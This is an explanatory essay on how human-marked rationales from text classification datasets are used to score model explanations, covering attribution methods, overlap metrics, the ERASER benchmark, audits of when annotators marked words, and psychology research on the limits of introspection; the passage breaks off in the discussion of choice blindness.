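# Human rationales collected after a classification decision, and what they can show about explanations

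## What human rationales are and how they are used to score explanations

A human rationale is the set of words or passages that a person marks in a text as support for a label. Most rationales come from work on text classification, the task of sorting texts into fixed categories, such as positive and negative film reviews or hateful and non-hateful social media posts. To give a program examples to learn from, researchers pay annotators to read thousands of texts and choose a category, the label, for each one. Some researchers also ask the annotators to highlight the words that justify the label.

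For example, most annotators would label the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb throughout" as positive. If asked which words support that label, one of them might mark "acting" and "superb".

*Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations. Researchers use these explanations as extra training data for classifiers, as examples from which models learn to produce explanations, and as the standard for scoring the explanations that models produce. Scoring depends heavily on what annotators were asked to mark. Some dataset builders ask for words that justify, indicate or determine the label, while others ask for words that are merely useful for it, and Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that these differences in wording affect what people mark. It also matters whether annotators should mark all the evidence or just enough to support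 the label.

Timing matters too. An annotator who first picks "positive" and then highlights words produces a post-decision rationale, and so does an annotator who highlights words for a label that somebody else supplied. The alternative is a process record, a trace of what the annotator looked at, uncovered or said before committing to a label. (A post-decision rationale is not a "post-hoc explanation", a phrase that usually refers to a method one runs on a trained model.)

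### How attribution methods explain a classifier

A neural classifier takes in a text and returns a probability for each label, with nothing in between that a person can read. An attribution method tries to fill the gap by giving each input word a score for its importance to the output. To get a set of marked words, one keeps the few with the highest scores. These are the methods that matter most for what follows:

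- Gradient times input starts from the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if the numbers that represent a word changed slightly. The method multiplies this slope by the numbers themselves.
- Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradient along a path from an uninformative baseline input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.
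- Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it back through the network. Each unit splits its share among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions, until the score reaches the words.
- Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. A word's value is the average change in the output when one adds the word to a subset of the others, over all the orders in which one could add them. The number of subsets doubles with every word, so in practice people use approximations such as SHAP.
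- Occlusion deletes or masks one word and records how far the output falls. If the probability of "positive" drops from 0.92 to 0.55 without "superb", then "superb" scores 0.37.
- LIME deletes random sets of words, collects the classifier's outputs for the damaged texts, and fits a simple model to them. The weights of the simple model are the scores.
- Attention weights are numbers that many networks, transformers among them, compute anyway. They set how much each word's representation contributes when the network combines information from across the text.

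For integrated gradients the formula is short enough to give. With $f$ the classifier's output, $x$ the input and $x'$ the baseline, the score of the $i$-th input number is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

A word has many such numbers, and one usually adds up their scores.

These methods often disagree. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) shows a tweet for which different methods pick out different words and sometimes contradict each other. Anyone who wants to use one of these methods therefore needs a way to tell a good explanation from a bad one, and "good" has two separate meanings.

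### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output. Most later work cites these definitions.

It is easy to build an explanation that sounds plausible but is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect the model's actual reasoning. A second program trained on explanations that people wrote can produce a sensible text for each of the classifier's outputs, even if the text has nothing to do with the classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with such an explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it gives the judge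 no reason to be suspicious.

Faithful explanations can also be implausible. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) illustrates this with two explanations of a positive film review. The first highlights words a reader would expect and the second highlights words that look irrelevant, but both may accurately reflect how their classifiers work. Suppose a classifier has learned from its training data that reviews containing "throughout" tend to be positive. A faithful explanation of its decision on the example review would highlight "throughout". This would look silly to a reader, but an engineer would need it to find the fault.

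Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking people to judge faithfulness directly, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject measuring faithfulness by how much an explanation helps its users. Their example is an invented system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users of this system would be better at spotting errors, since the nicer-looking explanations go with the correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the classifier decides.

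Human rationales are used to assess plausibility, but they stand in for readers' judgments, because few studies ask readers whether an explanation convinces them. Most compute how far the words marked by the model overlap with those marked by an annotator. This overlap can be low even when both sets of words make the same point. In *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022) warn that there is no guarantee that such scores represent human intuition well.

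### Measuring the overlap

Suppose that a classifier labels the example review positive and that an attribution method marks {thin, but, superb}. The annotator, after choosing "positive", marked {acting, superb}. Write $M$ for the model's set and $H$ for the human one. Precision is the share of the model's words that the human also marked, and recall is the share of the human's words that the model found:

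$$P = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|} = \frac{1}{3}, \qquad R = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Token F1 combines them as a harmonic mean (a token is a word or a piece of one, as the classifier reads it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|M \cap H|}{|M|+|H|} = \frac{2}{5} = 0.40 .$$

Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the shared words by all the words that either side marked:

$$IoU = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|} = \frac{1}{4} = 0.25 .$$

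For a single text, IoU and token F1 can each be computed from the other, since $F_1 = 2\,IoU/(1+IoU)$. They therefore rank explanations of that text in the same order. An IoU of 0.25, for example, corresponds to a token F1 of 0.40.

Papers use a third name, IoU-F1, for different measures. The ERASER benchmark, described in the next part, compares spans, which are unbroken runs of words. It counts a span as found if its IoU with a human span exceeds 0.5, then computes F1 over the spans. In the example, the model's spans are "thin but" and "superb" and the human's are "acting" and "superb". Only "superb" matches, so the score is 0.50. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) drops the threshold and averages the best IoU that each span achieves. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the threshold version in its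 main text, but the formula in its appendix is $2\,IoU/(1+IoU)$, which is token F1 again and gives 0.40. Comparing IoU-F1 figures from different papers therefore requires checking which formula each one uses.

All of these measures need a definite set of marked words, and attribution methods deliver scores. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids the choice of a cut-off. One ranks the words by score, moves a threshold down the ranking, notes precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. A common way to compute it is average precision,

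$$AP = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k ,$$

where $P_k$ and $R_k$ are precision and recall for the top $k$ words. If the method ranks the words of the review as superb, thin, but, acting, and then the rest, the human's two words appear at ranks one and four, with precision 1 and 2/4, and the average is 0.75. With the order thin, but, superb, acting, it is only 0.42, although the top three words are the same. AUPRC also has a chance level that varies with the dataset. Random scores get roughly the share of words that the humans marked, so a value of 0.5 can be excellent for long documents with few marked words and worthless for short ones with many.

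### The ERASER benchmark

Before 2019, researchers tested explanations on different datasets with different measures, so their results weren't comparable. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven datasets into one format, with a label and a human rationale for each text. The tasks range from film reviews to questions about clinical trials. Most of the material came from older datasets, whose builders had collected the rationales in their own ways. *ERASER* also supplied the overlap measures above, baseline results and code, which gave researchers an obvious way to score new explanation methods.

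DeYoung and colleagues were careful about what the overlap meant. They wrote that agreement with human rationales assesses plausibility and does not establish whether the model relied on those words. For faithfulness they proposed two other measures that need no human marks. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label for text $x$, and $r$ the words that the explanation marks. Then

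$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

Comprehensiveness is high if the classifier's confidence drops when the marked words are removed. Sufficiency is low if its confidence stays high when it is given only the marked words. For methods that give each word a score, the benchmark averages both measures over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%.

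Their own results show how far plausibility and faithfulness can diverge. The table gives comprehensiveness and AUPRC against the human marks for three of the seven datasets. Higher is better for both measures.

| Dataset | Measure | Attention | LIME | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | AUPRC | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | AUPRC | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
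| | Comprehensiveness | 0.080 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | AUPRC | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| | Comprehensiveness | −0.002 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

On the film reviews, where the classifier was very accurate, attention agreed with people better than LIME did, but LIME found more of the words that affected the output. On CoS-E, LIME agreed with the annotators less well than random scores did, but removing its top words hurt the classifier about three times as much as removing random ones. On the clinical trials, attention matched the human marks far better than chance, but deleting the words it ranked highest made no difference. That classifier was poor, so I would not rely too heavily on this result.

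 On two other datasets, FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME led on both measures, so the two qualities can coincide.

Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) later found the same pattern in *EvalxNLP*, when they compared eight attribution methods on film reviews. SHAP ranked first on all three overlap measures, but last or second to last on three of the four faithfulness measures.

ERASER's measures are still in general use, and Muscato and colleagues build on them in 2026, but the caution that originally came with them has weakened. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), for instance, describes the highlights in a hate speech dataset as possible "ground-truth explanations". Yet annotators agree only partly on what to highlight. When DeYoung and colleagues checked agreement, individual annotators reached an average token F1 of 0.80 against their group's majority vote on film reviews,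 and 0.62 on yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages.

### Two references for one review

The overlap formulas use $H$ only as a set of words, and they have no term for when the annotator marked them. Suppose the annotator of the example review had worked in a set-up that logged which words she consulted before she chose a label, by tracking her gaze or making her uncover the words one at a time, and that the log was {thin, but, superb}. The same explanation from the same classifier would then have a token F1 of 1 and an IoU of 1 against this process record, compared with 0.40 and 0.25 against the post-decision rationale {acting, superb}.

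The right reference depends on the claim the score is meant to support. If the claim is that the explanation contains the reasons a person would give for calling the review positive, the post-decision rationale is the natural reference, and the explanation scores rather badly against it. If the claim is that the explanation identifies the words people use while deciding, the process record is a better reference, although looking at a word doesn't prove that the person used it. Claiming that the classifier itself uses those words also requires evidence of faithfulness, which neither reference can provide.

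The two sets can differ even if the annotator hasn't forgotten or invented anything. An annotator may consider "thin" while deciding, but because it counts against the film, they are right to leave it out when asked which words support "positive".

Still, a rationale is itself an explanation of the annotator's decision and, like a model's explanation, it may be convincing without reflecting how the decision was made. Schlegel and colleagues assume that annotators implicitly justify the label to themselves while choosing it. If so, highlights made a few seconds later may be a fair report of the evidence. But *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites work in cognitive science indicating that people may lack direct access to the processes that shaped their judgments.

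It is hard to check who is right for a given dataset, because a computer can log when the annotator clicks on "positive" but not when she decided. She may have made up her mind at "superb", or already at "but", which leads a reader to expect a turn for the better, and spent the remaining time finishing the sentence and moving the mouse. The process record would then include any words she looked at in that interval, even though they played no part in the decision. Similarly, highlights she made before the click could still be a justification of a choice she had already made. Even if a study guarantees that its evidence predates the click, it needs a separate argument to show that the evidence also predates the decision.

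## Finding out when a dataset's rationales were collected

Information about when rationales were collected is often missing from the paper that introduced the dataset, or scattered over several pages. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that dataset builders usually summarise their instructions instead of printing them. A typical summary is that annotators highlighted the words supporting the label, which is true whether they chose the label themselves or were given it. Secondary lists don't help much either. An online table from Utrecht University covers 29 papers with human rationales, with columns for the task, the annotators, the instructions and the purpose of the collection, but none for timing or for who chose the label. For seven of the papers, it gives no instructions at all.

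Anyone who needs to know has to reconstruct the procedure. It helps to start with the possible answers.

### Five collection designs

The designs differ in how far the label was settled when the annotator marked her words.

- Label supplied, then marking: the annotator sees the text together with a label that somebody else chose, and marks words that support it.
- Own label, then marking: the annotator chooses a label and then marks words that support her choice.
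- Marking during reading: the annotator highlights words as she comes across them and can settle on her label at any point.
- Marking required before the label: the annotator has to mark words before she may choose a label.
- Process record without marking: the annotator marks nothing, and an eye tracker or a similar device records what she looks at before she commits to a label.

If the annotator was given the label from the start, the design belongs under "label supplied", even if she marked words on her first reading, because she was already looking for words to support that label.

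When annotators mark rationales while reading, it is hard to tell whether the marks came before or after the decision, because an annotator may decide after two sentences and spend the rest of the review marking text that supports her choice. Without a log of the order in which she made her marks, a reader can't even tell the early ones from the late ones.

### The audit

Five checks are enough to place most datasets:

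1. Find the instructions in the wording that annotators saw. They may be in an appendix, a code repository or an exported survey file. "Your chosen label" and "the given label" point to different designs.
2. Work out the order of the screens. If the label buttons and the text share one page, the layout suggests an order without enforcing it, unless the page blocks marking until the annotator has chosen.
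3. Establish who chose the label that the marks support. If it came from a majority vote, some annotators may have justified a label they voted against.
4. Check whether the text stayed visible after the choice. If it did, the annotator could go back and search for support, and might mark words that she first noticed then.
5. Check whether annotators could revise their marks, and until when. A file that holds only the final marks cannot show which of them existed before the label.

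Many datasets grew in several rounds that don't always share a protocol, so the checks are worth repeating for each part of a release.

### One set of film reviews, several protocols

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) introduced asking annotators for rationales in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*. They worked with 2,000 film reviews, half of them positive. In their guidelines, they told annotators that "you can highlight the rationales as you notice them", and that anyone who kept going back to a paragraph to look for more was probably doing too much work. On this evidence alone, the dataset's rationales would be classed as marked during reading.

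For most of the film reviews in the dataset, the annotator already had the label when marking rationales. One of the three researchers marked 1,800 of the reviews for support for their existing labels, which came from the numerical ratings that the reviewers had given the films. The guidelines fit this arrangement too, since they asked annotators to "justify why a review is positive or negative".

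The person who marked the 1,800 reviews did not have to decide their labels, but general descriptions of the dataset are easy to misread on this point. In their introduction, Zaidan and colleagues explain the general idea of rationales by describing an annotator who highlights substrings that "significantly influenced her judgment".

In a follow-up, *Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008), six new annotators provided both the label and the rationales for 100 of the reviews, under the same guidelines. These marks do count as marking during reading. Wiegreffe and Marasović list a third collection, for which crowd workers marked 200 of the film reviews for the ERASER benchmark. A plausibility score "on the film reviews" could be based on any of these collections, so a reader first needs to find out whose marks the evaluation used.

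The 2007 paper also includes an early comparison between marking rationales for one's own label and for a supplied one, although that wasn't its purpose. Four annotators each worked through three sets of 50 reviews. They only chose the label on one set, marked words supporting a label they were given on another, and did both tasks on the remaining set. One of them, a paid student, took 0.25 minutes per kilobyte of text to choose the label, 0.40 to mark words and 0.40 to do both. All four were faster doing both at once than separately. Zaidan and colleagues concluded that people have to find some rationales in order to choose a label, so marking only makes them explicit.

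The annotators may have found their rationales while deciding on a label, but the times don't establish this. Labeling a text and marking its rationales together would save time even if the annotators looked for rationales after deciding, because they would read the text once instead of twice. They entered labels in a spreadsheet and marked words in an HTML editor, and the paper does not report which they did first. It also pools the two marking tasks in its agreement figures, so we can't tell from them whether supplying the label changed the marks.

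### Labels taken from an older dataset

e-SNLI and CoS-E are easier to place. In both cases the researchers took an existing dataset with labels and paid crowd workers to explain them.

e-SNLI deals with pairs of sentences. The label states whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second one, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (a "neutral" pair). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, showed workers both sentences and the label. The workers highlighted the words they considered essential for the given relation, then wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words in the same spelling.

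The clearest statement that workers saw the label is in the caption of a figure with examples. The section on data collection only implies it, through the phrase "the given relation". The marking rules also imply it, because they depend on the label. Workers had to highlight at least one word in each sentence for a contradiction, but could highlight words only in the hypothesis for a neutral pair. All rationales for neutral pairs are therefore in the hypothesis, regardless of what workers looked at in the premise.

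Workers also used the highlights to write their explanations. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, a 2023 paper on the same task, calls the highlights a side product of collecting those explanations. A worker who knows she will have to build a sentence from her highlights has a reason to choose words that make a good sentence.

CoS-E contains multiple-choice questions that call for common sense, such as what people are trying to do when they eat a hamburger with friends. In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) gave workers the question, the choices and the correct answer, and asked: "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" Workers had to highlight at least one word of the question before they could move on. Only one worker explained each question.

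In the same paper, Rajani and colleagues distinguish between explanations a language model generates without being given an answer, which they call reasoning, and those it generates after being given one, which they call rationalization. By that standard, the human explanations in CoS-E are also rationalizations. The paper nearly acknowledges this when it calls one of its experiments unfair because the person who wrote the explanation had access to the correct answer.

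### Labels the annotators chose

Sen and colleagues collected rationales for Yelp reviews in *Human Attention Maps for Text Classification* (2020). The instructions, as Utrecht University reproduces them, list two numbered tasks. Annotators identify the sentiment of the review as positive, negative or neither, then highlight all the words "indicative of the chosen sentiment". Annotators therefore chose their own label before marking words, though the title could suggest a record of where people looked while reading. The table has several similar cases, including one in which five legal experts predicted the outcome of Indian Supreme Court cases and then marked the sentences that explained it. None of the 29 entries clearly describes a design that required marks before the label.

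In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) deliberately had annotators choose a label for each text before marking the words that supported it. The texts were two collections of review sentences and 500 questions from CoS-E. They observe that builders of rationale datasets typically supply the labels, and argue that explaining other people's choices invites errors. They also wanted to compare six demographic groups, and a supplied label might have suited the intuitions of some groups better than others.

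This is also the easiest of the datasets to audit. The appendix reproduces the full instructions and shows what the annotators saw, and the exported surveys are online. The label buttons appear above the words to mark on the same page, so the text stayed in view throughout. The instructions for the CoS-E questions explicitly tell annotators to select the answer first and then mark the words. The page layout alone would not stop an annotator from clicking on a few words first, but an auditor can check the survey files for that possibility.

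The repeated CoS-E questions also give an idea of how often a supplied label can hide an annotator's disagreement. One annotator from each of the six groups answered every question, and all six agreed on only 161 of the 500. On the other 339, at least one preferred a different answer. Under the original CoS-E protocol, that person would have had to justify an answer she did not believe in, and the data would not have shown that she disagreed.

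The rationales in *HateXplain* justify a mix of labels that annotators chose themselves and labels they were given. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2021) had three crowd workers classify each of about 20,000 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and took the majority's choice as the label. If the label was hateful or offensive, they then asked annotators to highlight the parts of the post that could justify it. According to a footnote, they tried to have the original annotators do the highlighting, but this "was not always possible".

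Some marks come from people who had classified the post themselves and others from people who had not, and the paper doesn't report the proportions. This is easy to miss because the abstract describes the rationales as the portions of the post on which the annotators' "labelling decision" is based. The difference matters more than it would in an easy task, since annotators often disagreed about the label. Their agreement was 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

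Process records, such as eye-tracking data, are often in separate datasets from the rationales, but sometimes cover the same texts. The 263 film review sentences that Jakobsen and colleagues used come from ZuCo, which contains eye-tracking data for 400 such sentences. An audit that uses these records also has to establish whether the readers were choosing a label while the device recorded them. If they were only reading, the data can show how they read the sentences but not how they classified them.

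The table puts these datasets side by side.

| Dataset | Timing | Label source | Question asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1,800 texts | Label supplied, then marking | Ratings by the reviews' writers | Highlight words that would tell someone to see the film, or not to |
| Film reviews, 100 texts with six annotators | Marking during reading | The annotator | The same |
| e-SNLI | Label supplied, then marking | Existing dataset | Highlight words essential for the given relation |
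| CoS-E | Label supplied, then marking | Existing dataset | Highlight words that justify the correct answer |
| Yelp reviews (Sen and colleagues) | Own label, then marking | The annotator | Highlight all words indicative of the chosen sentiment |
| HateXplain | Label first, own and supplied mixed | Majority of three annotators | Highlight parts that could justify the final class |
| Review sentences of Jakobsen and colleagues | Own label, then marking | The annotator | Mark all words that show evidence for the chosen label |
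| CoS-E questions of Jakobsen and colleagues | Own label, then marking | The annotator | Mark each word whose removal would lower confidence in the chosen label |
| ZuCo | Process record without marking | Existing dataset | None |

The two CoS-E collections differ in whether annotators were given the label, in the question they were asked, and in who the annotators were. Any of these could explain a difference between the two sets of marks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of supplying the label.

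### When details are missing

Readers can usually work out whether workers chose the label or marked the text first, but it is harder to find out whether workers revised their marks. In their accounts of data collection, the papers on e-SNLI, CoS-E and HateXplain do not state whether workers could change their marks before submitting, and they mention no log of individual clicks. e-SNLI and CoS-E used automatic checks that blocked a submission until it met the rules, so some workers probably added highlights just to pass the checks.

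Sometimes even the instructions don't specify whether the label or the rationale comes first. In one of the entries from Utrecht University, students had to highlight the sections of a comment they considered personal attacks. They may have judged the comment as a whole and then looked for the offending words, or highlighted whatever they noticed and based the label on that.

If the order remains unknown, it is safest to treat the marks as post-decision rationales, since the annotators offered the marked words in support of the label regardless of when they marked them. A paper's failure to report the order is not evidence that people used those words while deciding.

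When we don't know who chose a label, we also can't conclude that the marks are the annotator's own reasons for it, only that they support it. Wiegreffe and Marasović warn that an annotator who is unsure about a supplied label may offer a hypothesis at best and a guess at worst. They recommend collecting the label and explanation from the same person or, where that isn't possible, at least asking the annotator whether she agrees with the label. One crowdsourcing study in the Utrecht table similarly asked workers why they agreed or disagreed with "Tom's decision", which let them report disagreement that would otherwise go unrecorded.

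Even when annotators marked the text while reading, we can't be sure the final highlights are the ones they made then unless we know whether they could revise them. An annotator who had settled on a label could have removed a highlight that no longer fitted it. In the example review from the previous part, she might have removed "thin" for this reason.

Guessing the timing from a general description of a dataset is risky. Wiegreffe and Marasović examined attempts to determine after the fact whether annotators had marked all the evidence or only some of it. Two research groups had reached opposite conclusions about the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and both had described e-SNLI in a way that its instructions contradict. Timing is at least as easy to get wrong, so it is better to write "not reported" in an audit than to assume the most likely design. The dataset's builders may still be able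 to provide the missing information by email.

### How later papers describe the same data

Recent papers that reuse these datasets tend to report what the annotators marked but not when. For example, *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) judges a model's attention against the e-SNLI highlights, which it treats as the words a plausible explanation should emphasise. A post-decision rationale is a reasonable reference for that purpose. The paper also quotes the instruction to focus on "non-obvious elements", but readers can't learn from it that the workers were explaining somebody else's label. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* refers to "ground-truth explanations" for hate speech. The phrase overstates what post-decision marks can show, unless it means only that people supplied the explanations.

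Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier to focus its attention on the words that annotators had highlighted in HateXplain. Its IoU-F1 with the human highlights was 0.539, compared with 0.222 for the best earlier model they tested. They describe rationales as text snippets that "guide and justify labeling decisions". "Justify" fits HateXplain but "guide" does not, because the annotators highlighted each post after the majority had fixed its label, and some had never classified the post they highlighted. They also write of rationales labelled by domain experts, but HateXplain's annotators were crowd workers on Mechanical Turk.

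The paper's paragraph on the dataset gives its size and classes and explains how the marks of several annotators were merged, but it doesn't mention the majority vote that came before the marking. The improvement is still a real gain in agreement with people's justifications. With one more sentence about the vote, readers would know not to take the improvement as evidence that the classifier had learned to decide as the annotators did.

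## Why marks made after a decision can differ from the evidence used

The words an annotator marks to justify a label can differ from the words that guided it in two ways. She may leave out a word that influenced her decision (an omission), or mark a word that did not (an intrusion). If $U$ is the set of words that influenced the decision and $H$ is the set she marked, the omissions are $U \setminus H$ and the intrusions are $H \setminus U$.

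The two errors affect different scores. Suppose the annotator of the example review based her decision on the three words she had consulted. An explanation that identified exactly those words would lose precision because she did not mark "thin" or "but", and recall because she marked "acting", which she had not used.

Some causes of these errors are better supported than others. One is clear from the annotation instructions, but the evidence for most of the others comes from psychology experiments in which participants did not mark text.

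### Marking only the words that favour the label

A review can contain both praise and criticism, so its label often depends on which outweighs the other. But Tan (2021) points out in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* that researchers often ask annotators to identify only the words that support the label. An annotator who weighed "thin" against "superb" before labeling a review positive would then have to leave out "thin", even if she remembered considering it.

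Suppose an annotator judges a review as if by adding up scores for its words, with "thin" counting −1 and "superb" +2. The total is +1, so she labels the review positive. If she is then asked to mark the words that support her label, she marks only "superb". She would have marked the same word if the review had contained no criticism, so her marks don't show how close the decision was. Asking her to mark the words on both sides would avoid this omission.

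Some decisions also depend on what a text lacks. Tan gives the example of detecting personal attacks, where the label "no personal attack" means by definition that the text contains no evidence of one. An annotator who labels a comment harmless because she found no insult in it has nothing to highlight. A form that requires at least one highlight for every text, as the CoS-E form did, would force her to mark words that played no part in her decision. HateXplain avoided this problem because it collected highlights only for hateful and offensive posts.

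### Lack of access to one's own reasons

One-sided marking assumes that the annotator knows what influenced her. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often don't. In their view, someone explaining a judgment works out which causes would be plausible and reports those, rather than remembering how she reached it.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. Unlike knit or sheerness, position on a table doesn't sound like a reason to prefer a stocking. If annotators work in the same way, they will mark words that sound like good reasons for their decision and omit influences that don't, such as a word's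 place at the start of a review.

The same article reports a study by Nisbett and Bellows that measured the accuracy of such explanations. Participants read a long job application and judged the applicant in four respects. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, so they could calculate how much each detail affected each judgment. Participants then estimated these effects, as did observers who had not read the application and knew only a brief description of each detail. The table gives the correlations.

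| Judgment | Participants' estimates with true effects | Participants' estimates with observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where most people share a clear idea of what should count, but the observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of access to one's own mental processes only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. By that standard, marking "superb" in a positive review shows very little about how the annotator decided, because anyone who knew the label would mark it too. However, each correlation is based on only five details, so the low values are imprecise.

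Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on perception of cognitive processes*, objected that the tests were statistically inappropriate and that no result could have refuted Nisbett and Wilson's claim as it stood. They reanalysed the Nisbett and Bellows data and found clear evidence that participants had some access to their reasons. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that participants may have given the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that this was possible in some of their studies. They had also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

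A further weakness of the stockings study is that, according to *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014), it fails at least one of the criteria that a test of awareness should meet. The problem may be that the interviewer did not ask about the order in which shoppers compared the stockings. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that the position effect arose because shoppers look from left to right and hold off choosing until they have seen the later items. A shopper who did this could truthfully say "the last pair seemed at least as good as the others" and also truthfully deny that she chose it for being on the right, because position would have affected her choice only through the order of comparison.

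The dispute never reached a clear result. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes the psychologist Peter White, who wrote in 1987 that the original proposal had failed mainly because nobody could test it. That left a simpler hypothesis, that information about one's own mental activity does not make reports of causes much more accurate, and White judged the tests of it inconclusive. White's own experiment had seemed to show that memory of the process does improve accuracy, but *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalyses the data and finds no evidence for this. White's review of the debate a year later describes several layers of inconclusive results.

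For someone using a dataset of rationales, whether annotators mark the words that influenced their decisions matters more than whether they have access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports of their reasons to be accurate when the real influences are easy to notice, are plausible, and have few plausible alternatives. "Superb" in a one-sentence review meets all three conditions. A long review with thirty words of praise fails the third, because an annotator who made up her mind after the first few could sincerely mark later ones that didn't influence her decision.

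### Forgetting and reconstruction

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted most of Nisbett and Wilson's findings but attributed them to the way researchers had asked their questions. In their theory, people can report what they are currently attending to because it is in short-term memory. Once their attention has moved on, they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, and may recall nothing, or something related but different. People often fill these gaps by inference. Some steps, such as recognising a familiar word, never reach attention, so any account of them can only be an inference.

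A person's report is likely to be accurate if they attended to the information during the task, gave the report straight afterwards, and were asked about that particular occasion. Many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed violated at least one of these conditions. People could not have answered some of the questions by remembering their own thinking, such as why they had behaved differently from a group they had never seen, or how they would have reacted to a different situation.

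The typical annotation task is poorly suited to recovering the evidence an annotator used. People can lose the contents of short-term memory within seconds if they have to do something else, such as repeatedly subtracting seven from a number. After an annotator clicks "positive", she immediately has to read the next instruction and reread the review. She can also answer the question "Which words support the label?" from the text alone, without remembering how she made her decision. Her answer may therefore include plausible reasons she has inferred (intrusions) and leave out real ones she has forgotten (omissions).

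The two articles draw opposite lessons from an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and most of them soon thought of turning a cord into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint afterwards. Nisbett and Wilson doubted even these reports, because participants who had first seen a useless hint credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon noticed that the people who did not mention the hint had described the solution as coming in a single step, while everyone who described several steps remembered it.

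If the same is true of annotation, marks on a review the annotator had to puzzle over may be a better record of the evidence she used than marks on an obvious one. Practice should matter too, since Ericsson and Simon found that people report less about processes that have become automatic through repetition. An annotator's marks on her five-hundredth review may therefore show less about the evidence she used than her marks on her fifth.

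Delay should make both errors more likely. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, because people forget what influenced them and may invent influences that fit their theories. An annotator who marks words days after choosing the labels would be especially prone to this problem.

Ericsson and Simon also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a protocol is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". That rule is sensible for remarks people make while working on a problem, but it doesn't extend to words they mark afterwards, because some of those may be inferences.

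### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's explanations were wrong on average, but not which person's explanation was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues solved this problem with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to pick the more attractive one in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed participants the photograph they had rejected and asked them why they had chosen it.

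Participants immediately noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps. Including suspicions they voiced in the interview afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. Swaps between very different faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

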